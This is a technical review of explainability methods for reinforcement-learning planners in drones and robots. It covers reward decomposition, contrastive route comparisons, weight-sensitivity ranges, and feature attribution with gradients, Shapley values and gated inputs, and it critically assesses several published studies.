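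If a shaping reward affected the choice, an explanation that leaves it out is not faithful. Relabelling it as "distance" would also be wrong, because earning the reward doesn't shorten the drone's route. The simplest solution is to list it as a separate item with a label such as "training aid".

Potential-based shaping, a common form of shaping, should cancel out of an RDX. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ is a score for the situation, such as the negative of the remaining distance. Over a whole flight the intermediate scores cancel, so if Φ is zero at the end, the total is −Φ at the starting point, whichever route the drone takes. An exact shaping critic would therefore give River and Direct the same value, and a large difference between them would point to an error in the critic. Freitag and colleagues use this form to reward their mobile robot for progress along a planned path.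 Li and colleagues' reward for moving closer lacks the factor γ, so with discounting its total depends on how early the drone makes its progress.

Freitag and colleagues also penalise the robot for straying from the planned path, to keep its movements predictable. Predictability is a real preference rather than a training aid, so an explanation should name it separately instead of counting it under distance or safety.

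### Discounted kilometres

With γ below 1, a distance critic estimates a discounted distance, which is shorter than the actual route. If the drone decides every 500 metres and γ is 0.95, the critic estimates 4.0 km for River, which is 5.0 km long, and 3.4 km for Direct, which is 4.0 km long. An operator comparing these estimates would think River is about 650 metres longer than Direct, when it is a kilometre longer.

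Discounting can also change which route has the lowest total cost, because it reduces costs near the end of a long route the most. If the costs are spread evenly along each route, discounting lowers River's total from 10.7 to 8.59 and Ridge's from 11.5 to 8.61, so River's lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.02. Discounting also gives later safety risks less weight, so a risk in the last of River's ten steps counts for 63% as much as the same risk in the first.

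As long as every flight ends, a designer can train a second set of critics with γ = 1, purely for display. These would give operators undiscounted estimates in kilometres and watt-hours, but the planner chose its route using the discounted figures, so the record should include both.

Other adjustments to the reward cause the same problem. Lemos multiplied all three rewards by ten above 1,915 metres to steady the training, so a difference of 2 meant something different above that height than below it. A critic trained on Qin and colleagues' energy term would not give values in watt-hours either, because their reward includes a sigmoid.

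### When a safety filter overrides the policy

Many vehicles have a safety filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. The physics-based controller on Mao and colleagues' legged robot is one example. When the filter overrides the policy, the reward no longer explains what the vehicle does.

Suppose a filter blocks River because of a temporary airspace closure, and the drone flies Ridge. The RDX for Ridge against River is −1.5 on distance, +0.3 on energy and +0.4 on safety. An interface that displayed only the gains would give the plausible but false explanation that the planner chose Ridge to save energy and improve safety. The planner preferred River, and the drone flew Ridge because of the closure. The RDX total of −0.8 shows that Ridge scored lower than River, so a planner that picks the highest total would not have chosen it. The system should record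 the action that the policy proposed, the action that the vehicle took, and the rule that caused the change.

Filters also affect training, so the critics should learn from the action the robot carried out, as the critic in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* does. The next action in each update should pass through the filter as well. Even then, a planner that always trains with a filter may rarely collide with anything, and its safety critic could estimate that flying at a wall carries almost no risk, which is true only while the filter works.

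### When a critic is wrong

Some errors are easy to spot once the factors are separate. A critic for a penalty should never predict a positive total, yet Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for a speed penalty in their HRA planner. They traced these to small errors early in training that later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues saw crash estimates drift above zero, so they restricted them to negative values. This didn't improve the landings, but it made the estimates easier to interpret.

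The estimates for a successful landing also stayed flat after touchdown, when they should have risen as the reward approached. The simulator gave the reward only after a delay, and the planner's inputs did not include how long the craft had been still. Adding that information largely fixed the estimates.

Lemos found that at 12 seconds the controller overestimated the comfort reward and briefly drifted off the target pitch, even though the aircraft was well within its comfort limits. An ordinary controller drifted in the same way but had no separate estimates to suggest the cause. The altitude critic also made errors, sometimes favouring pitching down when the aircraft was far above its minimum altitude. This rarely changed the decision, but it would have given a pilot reason to doubt the explanation.

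Errors that cancel are harder to find. If the distance critic puts River at 5.8 instead of 5.0 and the safety critic puts it at 0.4 instead of 1.2, the total is still 10.7. The planner makes the right choice and checking the total reveals no error, but the operator sees only a third of River's true safety penalty. Each critic's estimates must therefore be compared separately with flown or simulated routes, as the section on testing accuracy describes.

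## Comparing the chosen route with the routes rejected

An operator who asks why the drone is taking the River route usually has another route in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drove down road A. Anyone who asks why wants to know why it didn't take a different road, and the answer comes from working out what would have happened on that road, such as a longer journey. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation and the rejected alternative the foil.

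River's comparisons with Direct and Ridge showed that a reason can explain a choice over one foil but not over another. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Elmo drinks water because he is thirsty. His thirst explains why he drinks something, but not why he chooses water over tea.

The reward differences in the previous section compare single actions, each followed by whatever the policy does next. If a reactive controller turns the drone towards Direct and the policy then takes over, the drone may fly back to River, and we would learn little about Direct from the comparison. To compare routes, the foil has to be a complete route to the customer.

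### Searching for a route that is better on one factor

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a way to find such foils automatically. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. In their example, a robot crossing a building has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, meaning how much it drives through private areas. Its planner adds these factors together with fixed weights, as in our delivery example.

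The method first states each factor in units that a user would recognise. It gives travel time in minutes and safety as an expected number of collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, and a total of penalty points would mean nothing to most people, so the method counts the places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive". A drone company could treat noise over houses the same way.

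The program then runs one search per factor. Each search looks for a policy that improves the factor by a set amount and costs as little as possible otherwise:

minimise Σ k_j C_j(π′) over all factors j ≠ i, plus k′ᵢ Cᵢ(π′), subject to Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π) − δᵢ

Here π is the chosen policy and π′ the alternative. C_j is the rescaled cost of factor j, and k_j is its weight. Jᵢ is the expected value of factor i in its own units, and δᵢ is the required improvement. The constraint already forces this improvement, so factor i keeps only a small weight, k′ᵢ. With no weight at all, the search could return a route that is needlessly bad on factor i. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other available route is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one.

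A search for a route at least half a kilometre shorter than River finds Direct, and a search for one with at least 0.005 fewer safety events finds Ridge. The result of the energy search depends on how much energy the designer asks to save. If the designer asks for at least 1 Wh, both Direct and Ridge qualify, and the search returns Ridge because its distance and safety costs add up to 7.3, compared with 8.0 for Direct. If the designer asks for at least 8 Wh, only Direct qualifies.

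If δᵢ is very small, the search may return a near copy of the chosen route, which would not help explain the trade-off. If it is too large, there may be no such route. In our example, no route has 0.02 fewer safety events than River. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow the search to miss the target, with a penalty for the shortfall, as long as the alternative is no worse than the chosen route on that factor. Ridge would miss a target of 0.02 by 0.01 events and River would miss it by 0.02, so the penalty must exceed about 120 per event for the search to return Ridge instead of River itself. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of target and penalty open, but suggest that the target could come from a user's question.

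The search also excludes policies that choose at random. Standard methods for constrained problems could meet a limit of 0.025 safety events by flying River half the time and Ridge the other half, but this doesn't help someone sending out one drone.

The method then puts the result into a sentence template, which Sukkerd and colleagues write in the first person, as if the robot were speaking. In plainer wording, the comparison with Direct would be: "Direct would be 1.0 km shorter and use 10 Wh less, but it would raise the expected safety events from 0.03 to 0.10 per flight. With the present weights, the savings are not worth the extra safety events." When no alternative improves a factor, the explanation states that the chosen route is already the best on that factor. River is not the best on any factor, so its explanation would not include such a statement.

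### What the explanations changed in an experiment

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method with 106 people recruited online and analysed the answers of 99. Each person received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to treat it as their own priorities. They then looked at three building maps, each with a route proposed by the robot, and judged whether that route was the best available for those prices. The robot had planned with the same priorities in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the rest.

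All participants saw the proposed route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw one to three alternatives, with their gains and losses. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding the comparison to these estimates.

The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with the explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, so this does not mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion words it that way. The published regression coefficients imply the following probabilities for a typical participant and question (arithmetic, not figures from the paper):

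| Scenario | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shared the user's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot had different priorities | 44% | 75% |

The first row starts from a baseline coefficient of 0.75, which gives odds of 2.1 to 1. Adding 1.34 for the explanations raises the odds to 8.1 to 1. Both figures in the second row also include −1.01 for the mismatch in priorities.

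The second row matters more for safety because it covers the cases where a user should object. Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance in these cases, yet they were about as confident as when the robot shared their priorities. With explanations, their confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. That would be worrying on its own, but their accuracy rose as well. About a quarter of the judgements in this row would still be wrong.

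The participants had an advantage over most operators because they knew exactly what a minute or a collision was worth to them and could work out the cost of each alternative with a calculator. The planner also had the exact transition probabilities (how likely each action was to lead to each result), so its figures for the rejected routes were exact within the simulation. A learned planner has to estimate these figures, and the template would present a bad estimate as fluently as a good one. The experiment does not show whether anyone would notice the error.

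### Finding alternatives for a learned planner

Sukkerd and colleagues' search needs the probability of every outcome in every situation, which most learned planners don't have. A developer can produce the alternative routes in other ways and fly them in a simulator to measure distance, energy use and safety events.

One option is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. *Optimizing Energy and Data Collection in UAV-aided IoT Networks* (Toure, Tsilimantos and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated drone that collects data from sensors around a city. The drone took the shortest path to its destination when all the weight was on energy, but flew closer to the sensors and collected about 87% of the data on average when all the weight was on data. The same network handled all eleven weightings in the test without retraining. To explain one flight, a developer could keep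 the starting situation fixed, change only the weights and see which other routes the policy takes.

Some of the rejected routes may be poor because the network learned them badly. Toure and colleagues also tested a flight that started and ended at the same place, where the best way to save energy was to move one step and come straight back. One of the competing networks sometimes failed to find this route when the number of sensors differed from the number used in training. If a rejected route came from such a network, the chosen route would look better than it should.

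Making a weight more extreme does not necessarily change the route. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) describes a single drone policy trained for many weightings of time and energy, and notes that changing the weights beyond a certain point produces no new outcomes. In our example, a planner that already prefers Ridge has no safer route to switch to, however high the safety weight.

Changing the weights can also miss good routes. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) trains truck policies to balance safety, time and energy, and aims for a set that contains one best policy for every possible weighting. A Pareto-optimal route can still fall outside such a set. Suppose a fourth route, Canal, had 5.9 km, 88 Wh and 0.025 safety events. Its cost at the present weights would be 11.3, making it the closest competitor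 to River. But the average of River and Ridge is 5.75 km, 87 Wh and 0.025 events, so under any weights at least one of those two routes has a lower cost than Canal. A planner that chooses routes only by weighted cost would never show Canal to the operator. Sukkerd and colleagues' search would find it with a limit of 0.025 safety events.

Toure and colleagues saw large gaps between the trade-offs their policies reached in the return flights, and they suspect that weighted sums were the cause.

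Retraining a separate policy for each set of weights is simpler but slower. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), on urban air mobility, trained policies for noise, energy or aircraft separation alone, and used them as reference points for policies that balanced two of these aims. The energy-only policy learned within a few episodes never to change altitude, which makes it a clear extreme for comparison. However, training is partly random, so some of the difference between two retrained policies may be due to chance rather than their weights.

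Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, use retraining differently. They divide a simulated robot's movements into groups, such as long leaps and short strides, and retrain a policy with one group missing from the data. If speed falls and energy use improves, the missing behaviour probably mattered for the trade-off between them. If both get worse, they suspect poor training data. The same check would help with foils, because a retrained drone that does worse than River on every factor may only be undertrained.

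A planner that does not use learning can also supply the alternatives. *ARENA* (2025), for example, describes one for drone inspections that generates a set of Pareto-optimal trajectories.

None of these methods guarantees that a learned planner chooses the best route. If the planner chooses River but the simulator rates Direct as better (10.2 against 10.7), the system should report a possible planning error instead of filling in a template that defends River. It also should not claim that the planner rejected Direct if the policy never compared the two routes, because that explanation would not be faithful.

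### Searching for routes with different shapes

Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, look for alternatives that differ in where they go and cost only slightly more than the best route. Their method starts from a policy that has already learned the value of each position, and works as follows:

1. Lay a chain of square cells across the map to form a corridor.
2. Train a local policy inside the corridor with Q-learning. Leaving by the side ends the attempt with no further reward. Reaching the far end earns the value that the original policy would achieve from there.
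3. Keep the alternative if its value at the start is at least a fraction ε of the original policy's value.
4. In use, follow the local policy until the robot reaches the end of the corridor or leaves it, and then return to the original policy.

Brindise and colleagues prove that the full alternative performs at least as well as its training value. This holds because training counts everything after the robot leaves the corridor as zero, while the real robot can carry on with the original policy and may still reach its goal.

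Brindise and colleagues tested this search on Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which a simulated agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid with holes in the ice. Each step went in the intended direction 90% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The search found one corridor with ε at 0.99 and a second when ε was lowered to 0.90. Over 500 runs, the agent reached the end of the first corridor 48.6% of the time and the end of the second 72.6% of the time. Two algorithms from a related field, Quality Diversity, did worse. The better one reached the end of the second corridor 38.2% of the time and found no usable policy for the first. The researchers describe this comparison as brief.

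If an operator picked the first corridor, the vehicle would stay inside it in less than half of runs. An explanation that presents a route by its shape should therefore include the probability that the vehicle will stay on it. The paper also derives a guaranteed minimum for this probability, but it was only 26.2% for the corridor that the agent completed in 72.6% of runs.

The method would need some changes before it could be applied to our drone. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, but our example consists entirely of penalties. With penalties, the test in step 3 would pass a worse route, because Direct's −12.0 divided by River's −10.7 is 1.12. Limiting the extra penalty, for example to 1.0 more than River's, would avoid this but would need its own proof. On a flat map, each added cell can also multiply the number of corridors by up to four, although the search drops unpromising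 ones early. No users evaluated the options, so the benefit to operators is plausible but untested.

### How far the weights could change

A comparison can also show how much the choice depends on the weights. If w is the weight of one safety event and the other weights stay the same, the three costs are:

- Direct: 8.0 + 0.10w
- River: 9.5 + 0.03w
- Ridge: 10.7 + 0.02w

River has a lower cost than Direct when 0.07w is more than 1.5, so w must be above about 21. It has a lower cost than Ridge when 0.01w is less than 1.2, so w must be below 120. The current weight is 40. An operator who would accept only 15 extra kilometres to avoid one safety event should prefer Direct, and one who would accept 150 should prefer Ridge. The same calculation works for the other two weights.

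| Weight | Present value | River wins | Below this range | Above this range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, per km | 1 | 0.47 to 2.3 | Ridge | Direct |
| Energy, per Wh | 0.05 | 0 to 0.18 | – | Direct |
| Safety, per event | 40 | 21 to 120 | Direct | Ridge |

This range is probably more useful to an operator than the weight itself, because more people could judge whether the value of a safety event lies between 21 and 120 than could defend 40 as the exact value.

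Each range assumes that the other weights stay fixed. An energy weight of 0.15 and a safety weight of 30 are each inside their ranges, but together they give Direct a lower weighted total (19.0) than River (19.4). The ranges also depend on which routes are compared. Without Ridge, River would appear to be the best route at any safety weight above 21.

The calculation describes the listed routes, but it does not show what a learned policy would do with other weights. If the policy takes weights as an input, a developer can test this by raising the safety weight in small steps and noting where the route changes. A policy that switches from Direct to River at a weight of 35, instead of the calculated 21, has not learned the trade-off exactly.

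### Who picks the foil

The content of the explanation depends largely on the foil, the alternative that the chosen route is compared with. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, reports that people select causes by looking at the difference between what happened and the foil. It makes sense to let operators name the foil when they have one in mind. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure for planners that don't learn. The program turns the operator's suggestion into constraints, such as "do not follow the river", and runs the planner again.

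In Schneider, Wu and colleagues' *CE-MRS* (2024), the operator of a simulated rescue team can ask why a robot is not doing a particular task. The system reassigns the task to that robot, recalculates the schedule and movements, and reports the main differences between the two plans. If the reassignment is impossible, the system indicates why, for example that the robot has no forklift. Schneider and colleagues also allow for mistakes in the data given to the planner, which a strange comparison may help the operator find.

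In a test with 22 people, half used CE-MRS and half used an earlier method that showed its comparisons in a table. Four of the six scenarios contained five planted errors each. People using CE-MRS fixed 62.7% of the errors, while those using the table fixed 29.5%. Both groups received contrastive explanations, so the gain came from what the explanations contained, such as the robots' capabilities. When someone made an impossible suggestion, the table method could report only that the suggestion could not be carried out.

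Neither group became better at judging whether the whole plan was correct. At the end, their judgements were right only 18.2% of the time with CE-MRS and 22.7% with the table. This result is less encouraging than Sukkerd and colleagues', although the tasks were very different. One possible reason is that Sukkerd and colleagues' program searched for strong alternatives itself, whereas people using CE-MRS could compare only the ones they thought of.

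A sensible design shows at least one alternative route from the planner and lets the operator add others. Ship's officers in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) valued having an alternative to compare, and some commented on how the system had chosen it.

### How a weak foil flatters the chosen route

Suppose the system compares River with a poor route of 7.0 km that uses 100 Wh and carries 0.12 expected safety events. The system could truthfully report that River is shorter, uses less energy and is safer, but the operator would then think that River involves no sacrifice. Restricting foils to Pareto-optimal routes prevents this, because each such foil must be better than River on at least one factor.

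A comparison can still be selective when the rejected route is Pareto-optimal, as Direct is. River looks like the cautious choice when compared with Direct. An operator who sees only that comparison would not learn that Ridge is even safer than River, or that Ridge is closer than Direct to River in total cost. A supplier whose product chooses which rejected routes to show for comparison has an obvious reason to prefer Direct here.

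Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, explain only the critical points of a robot's route, where the best and worst available actions differ by more than a set amount. A dead end can therefore make a point critical even if the two best actions are almost equally good. The explanation "We move east because it leads to the shortest route" would then make the decision sound important, when another direction might have been nearly as good.

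In their online study with 100 people, adding a reason like this raised participants' ratings of their own understanding and trust. Explanations that covered only the critical points lowered both ratings but took less time to read. Participants did not have to detect a bad route, so an explanation could have scored well by comparing the chosen route with a poor alternative.

The runner-up is a better default foil, provided that it differs enough from the chosen route. Otherwise it may just be River shifted ten metres further from the bank. Sukkerd and colleagues' minimum improvement and Brindise and colleagues' corridors are two ways to exclude such near-copies. In our example the runner-up is Ridge, and adding Direct would show the operator the routes that replace River at both ends of the safety range. The system should also record how it picked each foil, since an investigator can't otherwise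 tell whether River beat a serious competitor or a route that nobody would have flown.

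## Finding which sensor readings led to a manoeuvre

A supervisor, or later an investigator, wants to know whether the drone swerved halfway along the water because of a crane, a gust or a faulty sensor. Comparing River with Ridge does not answer this question. Feature attribution addresses it by scoring how much each input contributed to an output, such as the rate of turn.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. If one extra metre per second of wind adds 2°/s to the turn rate, the gradient for wind is 2. Developers often display gradients as a saliency map, a picture or chart that highlights the inputs with the highest scores.

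Gradients can miss large effects. He, Aouf and Song (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning*, give an example with a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The same thing happens when a drone is already turning as hard as it can to avoid a wall. Moving the wall by a centimetre would not change the turn, so the wall would get a score of zero.

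### Shapley values

The Shapley value avoids this problem by comparing the actual input with a different value instead of a tiny change. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the network's output. The method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order:

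φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ], summed over every set C of inputs that leaves out i

Here n is the number of inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in C, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

Suppose a controller has two inputs, the nearest obstacle and the wind. With a clear path and no wind, it turns left at 2°/s. It turns at 12°/s with only the obstacle and 4°/s with only the wind, but at 20°/s with both.

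| Order | Added by the obstacle | Added by the wind |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle first | 12 − 2 = 10 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Wind first | 20 − 4 = 16 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 | 5 |

The scores add up to 18, the difference between 20 and 2. The obstacle and the wind together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits the extra 6°/s equally between them.

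Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value meets:

- The scores add up to the whole change in the output.
- Two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- An input that never changes the output gets zero.
- If an output is a weighted sum of other outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

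The results can still be surprising. In an example from the same paper, two parties hold 49 seats each in a 100-seat parliament and a third holds 2. Each party gets a score of one third, because any two can pass a bill. Similarly, a sensor that looks minor could matter as much as the others when combined with them.

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of inputs, which means 65,536 combinations for 16 inputs. Software for drones therefore usually relies on approximations.

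### The reference behind each score

The starting value of 2°/s in the example comes from a reference input, a clear path with no wind. If an investigator instead uses a clear path with the present wind as the reference, the starting value becomes 4°/s, the obstacle gets a score of 16 and the wind gets 0. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the flight with different conditions. The reference has much the same role as the foil in a route comparison, so a log of the scores is incomplete unless it includes the reference.

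A trained network can't run with an input missing, so the method has to replace the inputs outside C. Using a single reference is only one way to do this. Many programs instead draw the missing values at random from past flights, without checking whether they fit the known ones. This can combine a camera image of the riverbank with a position in the town centre. The network has never trained on such a combination, so its output may mean very little.

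Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that most earlier work on reinforcement learning, including that of He and colleagues, used SHAP, a software package that treats the inputs as independent in this way. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) instead replace missing inputs with values that occur together with the known ones when the policy runs. This avoids impossible combinations, but an input that the network ignores can get a score because it helps to predict another input that the network uses.

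### A quadrotor that turned to avoid a tree

He and colleagues trained a controller to fly a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to a goal without a map. Ten times a second, the controller receives a depth image, in which each pixel gives the distance to whatever is in front of the camera. It also receives six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, and the drone's horizontal speed, vertical speed and rate of turn. It outputs a forward speed, a climbing speed and a rate of turn.

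The first layers of the network condense the image into a few features, such as one that responds to the edges of obstacles. He and colleagues calculate approximate Shapley values for these features and for the six numbers. For each feature, they take a map of where in the image it responded and weight it by the feature's Shapley value. They then add up the weighted maps to make a heat map over the image. A short text describes the action and names the two inputs with the highest Shapley values. The approximation is fast enough to run in flight, and it explains the commands of the actor, which steers the drone, rather than a critic's estimates.

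The reference is an image without obstacles, with the drone stationary and facing its goal 70 metres away. For this input, the network commands a forward speed of 3.71 m/s and a right turn of 4.15°/s. Flying straight ahead therefore counts as a change of 4.15°/s to the left, which the scores must account for. The text also describes actions relative to the reference. At the first step of one simulated flight, when the drone had only just taken off, the action was described as "slow down" because the commanded speed was below 3.71 m/s. An operator would probably take "slow down" to mean that the drone was losing speed.

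For the outdoor flights, He and colleagues retrained the network in a second simulator, at a fixed height of 5 metres and a maximum of 1 m/s. The goal was 35 metres away, behind a large tree. They explain three moments from one flight:

| Time | Turn command | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 23.3°/s to the left | Image features, with the heat map on the tree's edge |
| 11 s | 10.2°/s to the left | Image features |
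| 12 s | To the right | Angle to the goal |

By 12 seconds the tree had left the camera's view. The controller has no memory of earlier images, so it turned back towards the goal. If the drone had then clipped the tree, an investigator would have had a good idea from this sequence of where to look for the cause.

The forward speed was 1 m/s at all three moments, the same as in the reference, so He and colleagues explained only the turns. An investigator might ask why the drone kept its full speed while facing a tree, but there is no change in speed from this reference to explain, so the scores for speed add up to zero.

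The retrained controller reached its goal in 46 of 50 simulated flights and 4 of 5 real ones. These results measure the flying. He and colleagues did not test the explanations beyond showing examples that looked reasonable. They did not, for instance, erase the tree from the depth image to see whether the turn disappeared, and no operators used the explanations for a task. (The section on testing accuracy covers general tests of attribution methods.)

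An earlier version of the work, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020), acknowledges that some explanations "don't make sense" and says that the controller was not yet trained well enough. That may be right, but the attribution method could also be at fault, and the examples alone aren't enough to tell which.

An odd explanation may also be correct, and those explanations are the most useful. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes work that used saliency maps to show that an agent relied on an input that merely tended to accompany the right action. The scores from He and colleagues may show a similar problem. Over 20 simulated flights, the horizontal distance to the goal had the largest average influence on the climbing speed. This could be a sensible habit, or a coincidence of training flights that all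 started 70 metres from the goal.

### A no-fly zone that never moves

Mehmeti and colleagues drew bar charts of the saliency scores for their air traffic planner's inputs. The map is 40 by 40 nautical miles, with the no-fly zone in the middle, and at each step the planner can turn the aircraft 5° left, keep its heading or turn it 5° right. The planner's critic receives six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. Each input's saliency score is the gradient of the highest of the three Q-values with respect to that input.

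The influence of the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close to the zone. After that, the target had the most influence. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal.

However, the zone's centre is always at (20, 20) in the environment they describe. The gradient for its coordinates estimates the effect of moving the zone slightly, which never happened in training. The network's first layer multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds a constant. Because the coordinates never change, only the sum matters in training, and the network doesn't learn what effect a different position would have. The weights depend partly on their random starting values, so the gradient does too.

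The scores can still rise near the zone because the later layers of the network respond differently in different parts of the map. The charts also show normalised scores, so one bar can grow because the others have shrunk.

A Shapley value would give the opposite result. If the reference came from the training flights, the zone's coordinates would be the same in the reference as in the actual flight, so swapping them would change nothing and their score would be exactly zero. The planner could still avoid the zone, because it could have learned to keep away from the middle of the map using only the aircraft's own position.

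A developer could test whether the planner responds to the zone's location by changing the zone's coordinates to (25, 20) and checking whether the aircraft takes a different path. Mehmeti and colleagues report no such test, and the charts alone cannot confirm that the planner does.

### The best value and the choice

Mehmeti and colleagues' use of the highest Q-value causes a separate problem, which would remain if the zone moved. Suppose the critic gives these values for two of the three actions:

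| Situation | Turn left | Keep heading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50.0 | 49.9 | Turn left |
| Target one mile further away | 47.0 | 46.9 | Turn left |
| Heading different by 1° | 49.9 | 50.0 | Keep heading |

The value of turning left falls by 3.0 for each extra mile of distance and by 0.1 for each extra degree of heading. A saliency chart would therefore show a bar for distance thirty times as high as the bar for heading, even though an extra mile leaves the choice unchanged and an extra degree reverses it. The gradient of the difference in value between the two actions would be more informative here, because it is 0 for distance and −0.2 for heading.

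Shapley values have the same problem when a developer applies them to a critic. Beechey and colleagues show this on a small grid where north is always the best move. The total reward is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row, so the best prediction without knowing the agent's position is 8.5. Knowing that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a score of −0.5. But the agent would go north from either row, so the coordinate has no effect on what it does.

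Scores for the policy itself avoid this, but an investigator who uses them to find which reading triggered a manoeuvre still has to check whether the manoeuvre affected the outcome. In another of Beechey and colleagues' examples, an agent turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, and both routes are equally short. The sign completely explains the turn, but the agent would do just as well without it.

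*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that attribution for the chosen action alone cannot explain why the agent preferred it to the others. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed a score that takes the other actions into account. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount. Older saliency maps highlight the queen for this reason, although it has nothing to do with the move that the program chose. Puri and colleagues calculate

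S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

where Δp is how much the chosen move's relative preference falls when a piece is removed. A change that affects all moves equally leaves Δp at zero. K is close to 1 if the preferences among the other moves stay the same and approaches 0 if they change a lot, so a piece that mainly affects other moves gets a low score.

Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to 40 players, who solved 56.7% without a saliency map, 72.4% with the new maps, and only 40.8% and 24.6% with the two older kinds. A map that highlights the wrong things can be worse than no map. Because the maps explained a strong program's moves, they worked partly as hints. The experiment doesn't show whether they would help someone notice a bad move, which a drone operator would need to do.

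### Seven gates on a drone's sensors

Researchers at the University of Florida built the scores into the controller itself, so that nobody has to compute them afterwards. *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone that flies through a simulated part of Manhattan in changing wind. Its 16 inputs form seven groups:

- the direction and distance of the goal
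- the drone's velocity
- the wind
- the drone's position
- signal coverage
- the mission's weights for speed and coverage
- the distance to the nearest obstacle

A small network converts each of the controller's seven groups of inputs into 64 or 128 numbers, and a learned gate value between 0 and 1 multiplies all of those numbers. The software records the seven gate values at every step. The gated controller ended with about the same reward as one without gates, but took about 12,000 training flights rather than 7,000 to reach a stable success rate.

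Each group's share of the gate total stayed between about 12% and 17%, close to the 14.3% that an equal split would give. Several gates also rose and fell together. The correlation between the wind gate and the obstacle gate was 0.95, so a supervisor who saw the wind gate rise could not easily tell a reaction to wind from a reaction to a building.

The researchers then checked whether the gates followed the sensor readings. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves in time to match their shapes as closely as possible and then measures the remaining difference between them. Replacing the raw wind readings with the change in wind over one second reduced this difference by about 39%. The same replacement for obstacle distance reduced it by about 19%. The gates therefore seem to follow gusts more closely than steady wind.

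Both percentages compare two descriptions of the same readings, with the gates unchanged. They don't measure better flying or more accurate explanations, or compare gating with another method. The paper treats the match as an association and does not claim that the wind caused the gate to change, or that the gate caused a manoeuvre.

The gates are even harder to interpret because the network merges their output with a second encoding of all 16 raw inputs, which bypasses the gates. The wind readings would still reach the controls if the wind gate fell to zero, so a low gate doesn't show that the controller ignored the wind.

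A high gate isn't proof of influence either, because later layers can compensate. A gate of 0.4 followed by a weight of 5 has the same effect as a gate of 0.8 followed by a weight of 2.5. A developer could measure what a gate controls by setting it to zero in a recorded situation and seeing how far the command changes. They could then repeat the test with the raw wind readings replaced. Removing the parallel path would make the gates more meaningful, but wind could still affect the drone through the other groups' gates, because the network that sets the gates also reads the raw inputs.

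Toure and colleagues interpret their data-collecting drone in a similar way, using attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each part of its input. The network attended mainly to the ground sensors when one objective had all the weight, and almost entirely to the input containing the objectives' weights when the other did. They conclude that the network filters out irrelevant parts of the map. But they measured attention in the second attention layer, and the first may already have mixed information about the ground sensors into the other inputs.

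### From the input to the reason

He and colleagues, Mehmeti and colleagues and the Florida researchers all score inputs, such as wind, rather than factors, such as saving energy. A high score for wind could mean that the drone turned to save energy, to avoid being pushed towards a building, or to avoid a headwind that would have made it late. The Florida drone's reward has terms for progress, time, signal coverage, collisions and strong-wind zones, but none for energy, so its training gave it no direct reason to save energy, even when the wind gate is high. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret a high score for the zone's coordinates as a concern for safety, but give no evidence for this.

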